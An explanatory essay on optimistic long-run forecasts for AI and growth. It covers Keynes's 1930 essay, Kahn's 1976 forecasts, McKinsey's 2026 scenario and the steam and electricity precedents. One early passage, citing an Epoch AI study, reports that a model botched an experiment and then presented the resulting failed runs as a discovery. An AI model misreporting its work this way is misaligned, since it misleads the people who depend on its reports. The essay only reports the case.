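# Optimistic long-run forecasts for AI as a tool: what the next century or two might look like, and how the forecasts are argued

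## What is being forecast and how it is measured

Economists, technologists and philosophers have published many long-run forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to human life, some reaching a century or two ahead. The optimistic ones describe a world much richer and healthier than today's, in which people work less or not at all. They differ on how much richer people will be, how soon, and whether humans will still direct the machines. The predicted effect of AI ranges from about as large as electricity's to as large as the Industrial Revolution's or larger. Comparing the forecasts requires a few economic measures, a little arithmetic and a rough idea of where AI stands now.

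### AI at the end of 2026

AI systems do best where a computer can check the answer. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it working with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of code that a computer can verify step by step, and the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. AI systems are also improving quickly at long tasks. The nonprofit METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it would complete half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR published new results in November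 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The newest models have a time horizon of about one working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

Results are weaker where the work needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how models performed on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. The leading models met 65% of the standard for a human employee, which still means rejected or revised work. One model set up an experiment badly, so that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then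 reported those failures as a discovery. A November follow-up with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), again found none that met the standard. On real freelance projects, the best model tested by mid-2026 matched or beat the paid professional 15.8% of the time, up from 2.5% less than a year before, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. These tests cover only work done at a computer, and a forecast for the whole economy also has to include work such as nursing, building and farming.

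The forecasts often refer to **tool AI** and **agents**. Tool AI is AI that people direct and whose output they decide how to use. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions itself. People can use the same model as either. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract, reads it and then decides what to do is using the model as a tool. If they tell it to renegotiate the contract and leave it to act alone, they are using it as an agent. Companies already sell AI for use as an agent. For example, OpenAI advertises its GPT-6 Astra model for filling in online forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing software. So a forecast that AI will "stay a tool" is partly a forecast that people will keep making the decisions even when handing them over would be quicker.

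### Measures of growth

**GDP per person**, the usual measure of average living standards, is an economy's yearly output divided by its population, adjusted for inflation. In the United States it has grown roughly 2% a year for 150 years. The Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from this record in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026).

Output can grow because people use more machines and work more hours, or because they get more out of the same machines and hours. **Total factor productivity (TFP)** is output relative to the combined labour and capital used, and its growth is the part of growth that extra inputs do not explain. To combine the two inputs, economists usually weight each by its share of income. The **labour share** is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, as opposed to owners of capital. Suppose it is 60%. If output grows 3% in a year while capital grows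 3% and hours worked grow 1%, then

TFP growth = 3% − (0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 1%) = 1.2%.

The distinction matters for AI because a boom in building data centres raises GDP straight away, as any construction boom does. Any productivity gains the data centres bring to the rest of the economy show up in TFP, often much later.

The labour share also affects how much people who live on wages gain from growth. If income per person rises sevenfold but the labour share falls from 60% to 20%, pay per person rises to only about 2.3 times its starting level. The rest of the income goes to whoever owns the machines, which could be everyone, through pension funds or the state, or very few people.

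A **general-purpose technology** is one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and computers are the standard examples. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) contrast these technologies with nuclear weapons, which transformed war and diplomacy but have few other uses. They add that the large productivity gains from a general-purpose technology often arrive late, once people have developed the many complementary inventions it needs.

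### The arithmetic of compounding

If income grows at a rate *g* each year, after *t* years it has multiplied by (1 + *g*)^*t*. Over a century or two, small differences in *g* therefore produce very large differences in income.

| Growth per year | Time to double | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 2.7 times | 7.3 times |
| 2% | 35 years | 7.2 times | 52 times |
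| 3.5% | 20 years | 31 times | about 970 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 250 billion times | about 6 × 10²² times |

Raising annual growth from 2% to 3.5% would look unremarkable in any single year, but after a century it would leave people more than four times as rich as they would have been at 2%. At 30%, the threshold economists use for explosive growth, an economy would grow as much in about 15 years as it would in two centuries at 2%. The last row also shows that nobody can sensibly extend 30% growth for a hundred years. A forecast of explosive growth therefore has to describe a temporary burst, and a good one gives some explanation of why it ends.

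It is easy to confuse total output with output per person. If the population grows 1% a year, total output must grow about 3% for income per person to grow 2%. It is also easy to confuse a higher level of income with a higher rate of growth. An invention that makes everyone 20% richer and then adds nothing more is worth about nine years of growth at 2%. That is a large gain, but it is small compared with two centuries of growth, and income afterwards grows at the same rate as before.

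### Continuation, acceleration and the end of scarcity

Optimists about AI make at least three different claims, often in the same paragraph, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The most modest forecast is that AI will *continue* the growth that earlier technologies sustained. Electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during the past 150 years, and the American growth rate stayed near 2% throughout. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), discussing Jones's essay, suggests that it may have taken all of these inventions to keep growth at 2%. On that reading, AI would be the next technology to sustain it. How much AI would add depends on how fast the economy would have grown without it. If growth would have faded to 1%, then holding it at 2% makes people about 2.7 times richer after a century than they would have been.

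A bolder claim is that AI will *raise* the growth rate, as the Industrial Revolution did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish this from the comparison with electricity. They call AI "transformative" if it changes most parts of life irreversibly, as electricity did, and "radically transformative" if it also produces a break in the long-run measures of human progress, which they think only the agricultural and industrial revolutions have done. Writers who use electricity as their precedent and then promise a new industrial revolution move from the first level to the second without an argument. The phrase "like the Industrial Revolution" is also highly ambiguous. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* uses it for the scale of the change, and notes that the researcher Ajeya Cotra quantified this as growth in world output of 20% to 30% a year. At 20%, the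 world economy would double in under four years, far faster than it did during the original Industrial Revolution.

There have been only two such breaks in history, which is thin support for predicting another. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also point out that each probably came from a cluster of technologies and social changes rather than a single technology. They think AI may be an exception, because it is a method that yields many technologies at once, from language processing to robotics. Jones considers an acceleration "distinctly possible" but expects weak links, the essential tasks that machines cannot yet do, to slow it.

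The third claim, that AI will *end scarcity*, differs from the first two because no growth rate implies it. For economists, a thing is scarce if having more of it means giving up something else. People 52 times richer than today would still have to give something up for a house on a particular beach. Conversable Economist objects that AI will not create more land or natural resources, so energy and physical goods will still have a cost. A defender could reply that cheap enough energy and robots would make most goods so plentiful that the remaining scarcities hardly matter. That may be right, but it depends on which goods machines can supply and what people will want once they have them, and we can't determine either from growth statistics.

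Someone can accept one claim and reject another without contradiction. An economist might, for example, expect both explosive growth and lasting scarcity. But the forecasts of continuation and acceleration conflict, since a century of steady 2% growth would confirm continuation and refute acceleration.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A **scenario** is a description of a possible future, with or without a probability. A **forecast** is a claim that something will happen, ideally with a probability and a date so that others can check it later. A **conditional forecast** falls between the two. It is a prediction of what will follow if a stated condition holds, such as AI reaching a given level of ability. Many of the most striking predictions about AI are conditional, and readers tend to drop the condition when they repeat them. If the condition has a 40% chance of being met, and the outcome has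 a 50% chance once it is, the chance of both happening is 20%.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true as written. A story with five independent features, each 80% likely, has about a one-in-three chance of getting all five right. Our World in Data also notes that any scenario with human-level AI needs many further assumptions about the surrounding world, which makes it hard to write one that doesn't sound contrived. A well-made scenario can still show that a combination of events is coherent, though not that it is likely. It can also show that a common assumption is optional, such as the assumption that very capable AI must act on its own.

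### What income leaves out

GDP per person is a decent guide to living standards when comparing a poor country with a rich one, but it is less reliable over two centuries. Nathan Rothschild, probably the richest man in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that a cheap antibiotic would now cure. No income of his time could buy the cure, so comparing incomes then and now misses part of what changed. The same problem will affect any comparison between 2026 and 2200. Conversable Economist raises the possibility that better health, perhaps several more decades of it for the average person, could matter more for well-being than any effect AI has on economic growth.

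GDP also leaves out leisure. If people produce twice as much per hour and choose to work half as long, GDP stays the same, though most of them would say their lives had improved. Nor does GDP show who gets the gains. If ten people each earn 10 and one of them comes to earn 110, average income doubles even though the other nine still earn 10.

Freedom is even harder to measure. Our World in Data lists mass surveillance by autocrats among the dangers of powerful AI, and an economy could grow quickly under such surveillance. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention measures of health, social well-being and how people rate their own lives, but the long-run chart in their paper plots GDP beside the capacity to make war, because historians have estimated both back to 2000 BCE. Forecasters are similarly tempted to predict what they have data on.

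### Kinds of argument

The main optimistic forecasts use different kinds of reasoning. Some argue from precedent, such as how steam and electricity spread and how they affected growth. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, relies on the slow pace at which organisations and laws absorb new inventions. The Futurama scenario imagines in detail a technological revolution in which AI remains a tool. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimates how much faster each field could move. His best-known estimate is a century of medical progress in ten years. Theorists of explosive growth argue from a feedback loop in which AI increases output and research, and these pay for more and better AI. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) combines that loop with the weak links that slow it in one model, fitted to American data.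 *Deep Utopia*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, mostly sets probability aside and asks what would be left for people to do if the technology succeeded completely. Surveys of economists and experienced forecasters collect judgments that may draw on any of these arguments. The oldest and simplest method is to extend a growth rate, as John Maynard Keynes did in 1930, the futurist Herman Kahn in 1976 and the consultancy McKinsey in 2026.

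## Forecasts from compound growth: Keynes in 1930, Kahn in 1976, McKinsey in 2026

The forecasts by Keynes in 1930, Kahn in 1976 and McKinsey in January 2026 all assume that growth will continue at roughly its usual pace, which makes them the most cautious of the optimistic forecasts. Enough time has passed to judge Keynes's and Kahn's, but McKinsey's is too recent. McKinsey expects AI to supply some of the growth.

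### Keynes's forecast for 2030

The British economist John Maynard Keynes first gave *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* as a talk in 1928, before the crash. He published it in October 1930, in the middle of the Depression, to look past the slump.

Keynes began by arguing that the average standard of living in the civilised parts of the world hardly changed between 2000 BC and 1700. Some periods were 50% better than others, or at most twice as good. He blamed a lack of important inventions and the failure of capital to accumulate. Both changed in the modern era, and he estimated that living standards in Europe and the United States had since risen about fourfold.

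To illustrate compounding, Keynes used the treasure that Francis Drake took from Spain in 1580. Queen Elizabeth invested about £40,000 of it, and Keynes wrote that this sum, growing at 3¼% a year, would have become £4 billion by 1930, equal to all of Britain's foreign investment. His arithmetic is slightly off. At 3¼% for 350 years, £40,000 becomes about £2.9 billion, and reaching £4 billion takes 3.34%. Over 350 years, raising the growth rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point increases the result by more than a third.

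For the next hundred years Keynes supposed that capital might grow 2% a year, and he judged that technical efficiency was rising by more than 1% a year. He then predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher by 2030, which means growth of between 1.4% and 2.1% a year. He didn't show how he got from the two rates to that range, but they do fit it. If his technical efficiency is roughly what economists now call TFP, capital has a weight of 40% and the population stays constant, then income per person grows

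1% + 0.4 × 2% = 1.8% a year,

or just under six times in a century.

Keynes's forecast was bolder than an extension of the long-run trend. A fourfold rise between 1700 and 1930 is only about 0.6% a year, and another century at that rate would have made people 1.8 times as rich. Keynes thought the pace of recent decades was a better guide than the average of the previous two centuries. His evidence included American factories, where output per head rose 40% between 1919 and 1925.

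The income forecast has held. At the 2% a year that Jones reports for the United States, income per person multiplies by 6.7 in the 96 years from 1930 to 2026. Britain has grown more slowly, and its income per person is between four and five times the 1930 level, near the bottom of Keynes's range. The forecast held even though Keynes attached two conditions, no important wars and no important increase in population, and neither was met. The Second World War began nine years later, and the world's population has quadrupled since 1930. The most likely reason is that war destroys buildings and machines but leaves most of the knowledge of how to rebuild them, while a larger population includes more people who invent things.

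### The fifteen-hour week

Keynes's other famous number came from an argument about needs. He separated absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only because satisfying them puts them above their neighbours. Relative needs may be insatiable, he conceded, but he thought people would soon satisfy the absolute ones and then prefer to spend their energy on other things. Most would still want some work to be content, so they would share out what remained, in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. (What people would do with the rest of their time, which Keynes called mankind's permanent problem, is the question Bostrom takes up in *Deep Utopia*.)

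Keynes stated his forecast of a short working week more loosely than his income forecast. He wrote that the economic problem might be solved "or be at least within sight of solution" within a century, and that avarice would have to remain a god for at least another hundred years. A defender can therefore date the short working week to some time after 2030. Even so, working hours ought to have fallen substantially by now.

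A fifteen-hour week is at most 780 hours a year. British and American workers averaged roughly 2,300 hours a year around 1930. Employed Americans now average about 1,800, Britons about 1,500, and Germans, who work less than people in any other large rich country, a little over 1,300. So with four years left, the United States has gone about a third of the way to Keynes's forecast and Germany a little under two thirds. Counting whole lifetimes narrows the gap somewhat, because people now spend more years in education and retirement. Someone who works 1,800 hours a year for 42 years and lives to 80 averages about 23 hours a week from the age of 18, which is still about 50% more than Keynes expected.

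Keynes's two forecasts would also have been hard to achieve together. To be eight times richer while working less than a third as long, people would have needed to produce about 25 times as much per hour, which is growth of 3.3% a year for a century. Even the bottom of his income range would have required about 2.6% a year, which no large country has sustained for that long. Americans could have a fifteen-hour week now, but if output fell in line with hours, they would earn about 43% of what they do, roughly the American income of around 1980 and still well above that of 1930. They took most of the gain as income instead, and economists disagree about why. *Revisiting Keynes* (Pecchi and Piga, 2008) collects economists' responses to the essay.

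One explanation is that relative needs matter more than Keynes allowed. People have to outbid others for much of what they want, such as a house near a good school, so no one can work less without falling behind unless everyone else does too. Another is that time off costs more as wages rise. If hourly pay has risen sevenfold, so has the pay given up for an hour of leisure. Robert Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer, emphasises distribution. In Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, he argues that hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. On this account, most workers never received the income that would have let them work less.

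Distribution can't be the whole explanation, because the people who did receive the gains mostly kept working long hours too. Germans work about a quarter less than Americans, even though output per hour is fairly similar in the two countries and Germans presumably also care about what their neighbours have. That suggests that holiday laws, union bargaining, taxes and the availability of part-time jobs explain much of the difference. If so, Keynes was wrong to assume that higher income would bring shorter hours without anyone having to bargain for them.

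### Kahn's forecast for 2176

Kahn published *The Next 200 Years* in 1976 with William Brown and Leon Martel, his colleagues at the Hudson Institute, a think tank. The book answered *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome that warned that scarce resources, famine and pollution would end growth within a century or so. Kahn and his co-authors saw 1976 as the middle of a 400-year "Great Transition". People almost everywhere had been few, poor and at the mercy of nature two hundred years earlier, and the three expected them to be numerous, rich and in control of it after two hundred more.

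Financial Sense, a finance website, reproduces the book's timetable, in which the world reaches a population of 15 billion, an average income of $20,000 in 1975 dollars and a total output of $300 trillion. The blog post *Herman Kahn's Great Transition* (2018) gives the starting average income as $1,300, so the forecast was for a 15-fold rise in two centuries.

| | 1976 | Forecast for 2176 | Average growth needed | Late 2026 |
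|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | about 4.1 billion | 15 billion | 0.6% a year | about 8.3 billion |
| Income per person (1975 dollars) | $1,300 | $20,000 | 1.4% a year | about double the 1976 level |
| World output (1975 dollars) | about $5.4 trillion | $300 trillion | 2.0% a year | about four times the 1976 level |

Kahn gave wide margins for these numbers. In a 1975 magazine article, reprinted in Spanish as *El siglo XXI no es motivo de desesperacion*, he put population between 7.5 and 30 billion, income between $10,000 and $40,000, and output between $100 trillion and $900 trillion. His central estimates also changed considerably between publications. In *Hudson Standard World #1*, Kahn and Martel (1974) projected an income of $5,000 to $25,000 by the end of the twenty-first century and thought the lower end more likely. A year later Kahn's central estimate for the same date was $20,000,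 and in the book he moved the date to 2176. In *Introduction to World Economic Development*, written for the sequel, he expected output to settle at 20 or 30 times its present size, whereas $300 trillion is about 55 times the output of 1976. It seems fair to read $20,000 as a round number meaning that everyone would be rich.

In the 1975 article, Kahn started from world output growing at about 5% a year and population at about 2%. That leaves growth of about 3% a year per person, which compounds to a 19-fold increase over a century. But he didn't expect those rates to last. He thought output and population would both follow S-curves, rising fastest around 1975 to 1985 and then flattening over a century or two.

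Like the Club of Rome, Kahn expected growth to stop, but for a different reason. Once a country's income reaches $1,000 or $2,000 per person, he argued, its middle class starts to have fewer children and other families follow. Later, people who have most of what they want stop giving up leisure to earn more. In a Hudson Institute essay on forecasting methods, he attributed the flattening to "relatively free choices by billions of people". He also thought physical limits were far away, and estimated that the earth could support perhaps ten times the population and one or two hundred times the output of his day. *Optimism Qualified* (Baldwin, 1976), a review by a professor of government, noted that the book was more guarded than this suggests. The book warned of temporary energy shortages and possible irreversible damage to the environment.

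Fifty years on, Kahn's argument about population looks very good. World population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968, several years before Kahn and Martel expected, and has since fallen to about 1%. It slowed mainly because families got smaller in countries that were growing richer and more urban, as Kahn had said, and not because of famine. The effect was stronger than he thought. The United Nations now expects the population to peak a little above 10 billion in the 2080s, so his forecast of 15 billion is probably far too high, though 10 billion is within his margin.

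Income is harder to grade because the result depends on the path between the two dates. On a steady path, income would grow by 1.4% a year and double in 50 years, which is roughly what has happened. The 2018 blog post calls the predictions "outstandingly accurate". But Kahn expected the fastest growth early on, and by that standard income is well behind. Kahn and Martel projected that income per person would rise from $1,250 in 1974 to $3,000 in 2000, a factor of 2.4. The actual factor was about 1.5. They had taken the boom of 1950 to 1970 as normal, but it ended around the time they were writing.

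There is also little sign yet that people stop wanting more income once they are rich, which was the other half of the S-curve argument. Growth has slowed in rich countries, but their governments and voters mostly treat the slowdown as a problem. Kahn also repeated Keynes's mistake about working hours. He had forecast that Americans would work about 1,100 hours a year by 2000, according to SourceWatch's *Herman Kahn*. In 1993 American men worked 1,905 hours and women 1,526, both more than in 1976. In the book he still expected most people to end up in unpaid "quaternary" activities done for their own sake, such as painting, hunting, gourmet cooking and demanding religions.

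### McKinsey's "Century of Plenty"

In January 2026 the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, published *A Century of Plenty*, a book about what it would take for everyone on earth to live at least as well by 2100 as the Swiss do now. Bradley, Leung and Smit, who co-wrote the book, call this "a choice, not a forecast" in a *Fortune* article, *The world needs 8.5x higher GDP* (2026). The book's claim is only that the world could get there, and it gives no probability.

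The authors discuss the numbers in McKinsey Global Institute's *How do we reach universal prosperity by 2100?*, a podcast. They assume a population of 12 billion, which they chose because it is the hardest case and not because they think it likely. Average income would have to rise about sixfold and total output 8.5-fold. Over 75 years that requires growth of

8.5^(1/75) − 1 ≈ 2.9% a year.

The forecast growth rate is close to the 3% or so a year at which world output has grown in recent decades, but much of that past growth came from a rising number of workers. The authors say that income per person would rise sixfold "just as it did over the last century", but the last sixfold rise took 100 years and this one has 75, so income per person would have to grow by 2.4% a year instead of 1.8%. Total output would also grow about twice as fast as in the projections they cite as standard, in which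 the world economy triples by 2100.

Poor countries would need to grow much faster than the average. The authors put the Swiss standard at roughly $80,000 per person. A country starting at $2,000 would need to grow 5% a year for 75 years to reach it, and very few countries have ever come close to growing that fast for that long.

Most of the work went into checking whether the planet could supply such an economy. Primary energy would have to rise two to three times, electricity 7 to 12 times and low-carbon energy 20 to 30 times. In the illustrative mix, solar and wind provide about 40% of energy and nuclear power another 40%. China already builds solar and wind power at roughly the pace the whole world would need, or well above it (the authors give both versions). Nuclear power would be much harder to build at the required pace. If every country had built reactors as intensively as France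 did in the 1970s and 1980s, the world would have added about 200 a year, but the scenario needs about 300. The authors say cheap batteries could replace some of these reactors.

Their main example for materials is copper. If all the copper now in use is 100 units, the scenario needs another 500, while known reserves worth mining come to about 150. The authors aren't worried, because reserves have doubled every 16 to 20 years as companies explored and mining improved. Reserves would need to grow a little more than threefold by 2100, which is less than two doublings. The argument is reasonable, and Kahn's generation was right to make it about the shortages people feared in the 1970s. But it is also an extrapolation, so the test of whether economic growth can continue partly assumes that reserves will keep growing. The authors also find that farmers could give 12 billion people protein-rich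 diets on the same land or less, with yields rising more slowly than they have since the 1960s. They expect warming of about 2°C if the extra income pays for clean energy.

AI matters because the number of workers will no longer grow as it did, so productivity growth would have to speed up by 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points, to about 2.7% a year. Bradley and colleagues write that AI, combined with other technologies, could add 0.5 to 3.4 points a year through 2040. At the top of that range, output in 2040 would be about 60% higher than otherwise, which is roughly all the extra output the scenario needs by 2100. At the bottom, it would be 7% higher, about a seventh of what the scenario needs, and some other technology would have to supply the rest over the following 60 years. The scenario doesn't depend on knowing where in the range AI's contribution will fall.

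Sven Smit, one of the authors, also uses the 8.5-fold figure to argue that automation needn't leave people without work. If machines do 80% of today's tasks and the economy triples, the remaining 20% grows to 60% of today's work, and two workers in five have nothing to do. If the economy grows 8.5 times, the remaining 20% grows to 170%, and there is a shortage of workers. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends heavily on the 80% figure. If machines can do more than about 88% of tasks, there is a surplus of workers again, and at 95%, less than half of today's work is left. Smit's argument doesn't explain why automation should stop at 80% while the economy keeps growing for decades.

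McKinsey is a consultancy that advises large companies, many of which want help with AI and big investments, and the *Fortune* article tells business leaders that large firms drive productivity and should keep investing. This doesn't make the copper figures wrong, but it may help explain why McKinsey tested physical limits in detail and then attributed the remaining obstacles to "hearts and minds", even though war, trade barriers and bad government have kept many poor countries from catching up.

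### The same destination with shorter hours

A month later, a group of economists including Thomas Piketty published a rival scenario. *Prosperity Within Limits* (Chancel, Mohren and colleagues, 2026) also has every country converge by 2100, at €60,000 per person, close to the level of today's richest countries. But the economists start from the climate and ask what kind of convergence keeps warming below 2°C.

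In their preferred scenario, income per person grows 3% to 4% a year in sub-Saharan Africa and South and Southeast Asia, about as fast as in East Asia over the past 75 years. In North America and Europe, it grows 0% to 0.5%. Rich countries still become more productive, but they take nearly all of the gain as free time. Average working hours around the world halve, to about 1,000 a year. Halving hours over 75 years uses up about 0.9 percentage points of productivity growth a year, so a rich region whose income grows 0.5% a year would still raise its output per hour by about 1.4% a year. This is close to what Keynes forecast, but with a later date and a working week of about 19 hours.

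Along with shorter hours, the programme shifts spending away from material goods and raises the share of working time that goes to education, health and public services from 11% to 43% (Norway and Sweden are already at 30% to 35%). North Americans eat about four and a half times less red meat. Deforestation stops, and forests grow back on former grazing land. The programme costs 10% to 12% of world output each year from 2030 to 2060, and the authors' "most natural solution" is for the world's rich to pay. Even with these changes, warming only just stays within 2°C.

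By contrast, warming passes 4°C in their scenario of "Productivist Convergence", in which countries converge at a much higher income without cutting hours or changing what they consume. This result is not directly comparable with McKinsey's estimate of about 2°C, because the scenario also leaves out the fast switch to clean energy, so the figure doesn't separate out the warming caused by growth itself. Chancel and colleagues also don't count on large-scale carbon capture, which they consider unproven, while McKinsey includes some. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly the world can build clean energy and whether carbon capture will work, both of which will become clear over the next couple of decades.

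The assumption that working hours will halve deserves more doubt than Chancel and colleagues give it. A halving is in line with the decline since 1800, as they say, but Keynes and Kahn both relied on that decline continuing, and in the United States it has largely stopped. Chancel and colleagues could reply that they are proposing a policy, not predicting what people will choose. The German figures suggest that policy can make a real difference, though Germans still work about a third more than the scenario requires.

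### What extrapolation got right and what it missed

Keynes and Kahn were both right that growth would outlast the crisis of their day, at a time when many serious people thought otherwise. Kahn borrowed an observation from the management writer Peter Drucker that someone around 1900 who had extended the trends would have described the later twentieth century surprisingly well, despite two world wars. Bryce Space and Technology, a consultancy that graded a large set of old long-range forecasts, found that those based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, but that forecasts about the economy were the least accurate of any field. Extrapolating income seems to be easier than naming the inventions that will produce it. Open Philanthropy (2017) reports that about 45% of the technology forecasts in an earlier book by Kahn and Anthony Wiener came true.

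The accuracy of these forecasts depended mostly on which period's growth they extended. Keynes chose recent, faster growth over two centuries of slow growth, and was right. Kahn and Martel did much the same with the postwar boom, and their figures for 2000 were far too high. Kahn gave the example of a country that has grown at 2% for a long time and at 6% for the past ten years, and said that the choice between those rates depends on a judgment about what is causing the growth. A forecast of this kind therefore relies on a theory of what causes growth, even when it states only a rate. Anyone who extends the past few years of AI progress to 2100 faces the same choice.

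Keynes and Kahn both assumed that people would choose leisure once their incomes were high enough, and they were wrong by a wide margin.

Two successes are a small sample, and Keynes's essay is probably more famous than other forecasts of its time partly because its income figure came true. The method also cannot predict a change in the trend. In Keynes's account of history, someone who extended the trend in 1700, with nearly four thousand years of data, would have predicted no growth.

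## Steam and electricity as precedents

The Industrial Revolution, a break in trend that nobody could have predicted in 1700 by extrapolation, is the main precedent for the claim that AI will raise the growth rate. Electricity is the usual precedent for the claim that the gains will be large but slow to arrive. Economic historians have measured both fairly well. In each case the machines worked for decades before they raised productivity much, and in Britain wages may have taken even longer to rise.

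### Steam and the slow Industrial Revolution

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but later estimates suggest that British productivity grew slowly for decades afterwards. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimates that total factor productivity (TFP) grew 0.3% a year from 1780 to 1831 and 0.75% a year from 1831 to 1873. At 0.3% a year, productivity takes about 230 years to double, so people at the time would have struggled to notice the acceleration. Economists had previously thought that TFP growth rose from 0.2% a year before 1800 to 1.3% over the next thirty years.

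Crafts also estimated how much of the growth in output per worker came from steam itself. His calculation for stationary engines between 1870 and 1910 has two parts:

- Steam power per worker grew 3.9% a year, and the engines earned 2.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year.
- A horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910, at constant prices. On 9.66 million horsepower that saved £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP, which over forty years comes to 0.05 points a year.

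With railways included, steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker before 1800, 0.02 from 1800 to 1830, 0.20 from 1830 to 1850, 0.38 from 1850 to 1870, and 0.21 from 1870 to 1910. Its contribution peaked at least 80 years after Watt's patent. Over the whole 150 years, steam raised output per worker by about 23%, which an economy growing at 2% a year gains in eleven years.

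Steam took so long mainly because the early engines wasted coal. Engines before Watt burned 30 pounds of coal to do work that took 12.5 pounds in his engines, 5 in the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century, and 2 in those of the early twentieth. In Lancashire textile mills, steam power cost as much in 1830 as in 1800. Steam did not catch up with water as a source of power until around 1830, when engines made up only 1.5% of Britain's capital. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power.

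The 23% is probably too low, because it leaves out gains that steam made possible elsewhere, such as larger factories in larger cities. Crafts thinks these gains were negligible before 1850, since inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. He thinks they were possibly much larger afterwards. Counting them would increase steam's estimated effect but shift it even later. He concludes that steam's contribution was never large enough to explain nineteenth-century growth by itself. A technology could therefore have as large an economic effect as the steam engine and still have a much smaller one than the Industrial Revolution as a whole.

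### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English factory owners growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Robert Allen (2009) named the period after him in *Engels' pause*. Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Over the next sixty years, wages grew faster than output per worker, rising 123% compared with 90%.

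| Period | Growth of output per worker | Growth of real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% a year | 0.39% a year |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% a year | 0.00% a year |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% a year | 0.86% a year |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% a year | 1.61% a year |

Allen attributes this to a shortage of capital. The new technology needed a lot of machinery and buildings, and in his model only people with income from property save. Capital could therefore grow only as fast as profits paid for it, and its owners earned a high return while it was scarce. The profit rate rose from about 10% to over 20%, and profits grew from a fifth of national income to more than two fifths. By the middle of the century there was enough capital for the technology, and wages began to rise with output. Workers also fared very differently from one another. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021),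 a later history, describes how factories competed with people who made goods by hand, so that some workers gained while others lost their livelihoods.

In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) uses newer data to dispute much of this. He finds that by 1820, fifty years into the Industrial Revolution, output per worker had risen only 16% and real wages 12%. On that evidence, wages grew slowly mainly because output per worker did. Crafts also argues that to find labour's share of income, economists should adjust wages for the prices of what Britain produced, which fell faster than the prices of what workers bought. On that measure, labour's share rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, and profits grew at the expense of landlords. He adds that such fast population growth would have cut wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries.

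The wage data are uncertain. Two other series that Crafts cites show real wages rising 35% and 47% between 1780 and 1840, which would remove most of the pause. It seems safe to say that living standards rose slowly for two generations, but not that profits were the reason. This matters for AI because people often cite Engels' pause as proof that a powerful technology can enrich owners for decades before it helps workers. The Industrial Revolution is an example of this if Allen is right, but not if Crafts is. Even if Allen is right, his mechanism would probably be weaker now that companies can borrow from pension funds and foreign savers.

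### How factories changed over to electricity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian Paul David replied in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, that electricity had looked just as disappointing in 1900. (A dynamo is an electrical generator.) He restated the argument in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). The main evidence for it is what happened inside American factories, which Warren Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982) reconstructed from the engineering journals of the time.

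In a typical factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines and, through holes in the ceiling, up to the next storey. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the product had to travel back and forth across the building as a result.

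Electric motors first drove factory machinery in 1883. Owners usually replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor in the basement turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. Switching to a motor saved money in small workshops, because small steam engines were very inefficient, but large factories could still get cheaper power from steam.

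In the 1890s some factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 such motors and could switch off idle sections. But these factories still used belts and shafts, and they kept most of the old layout.

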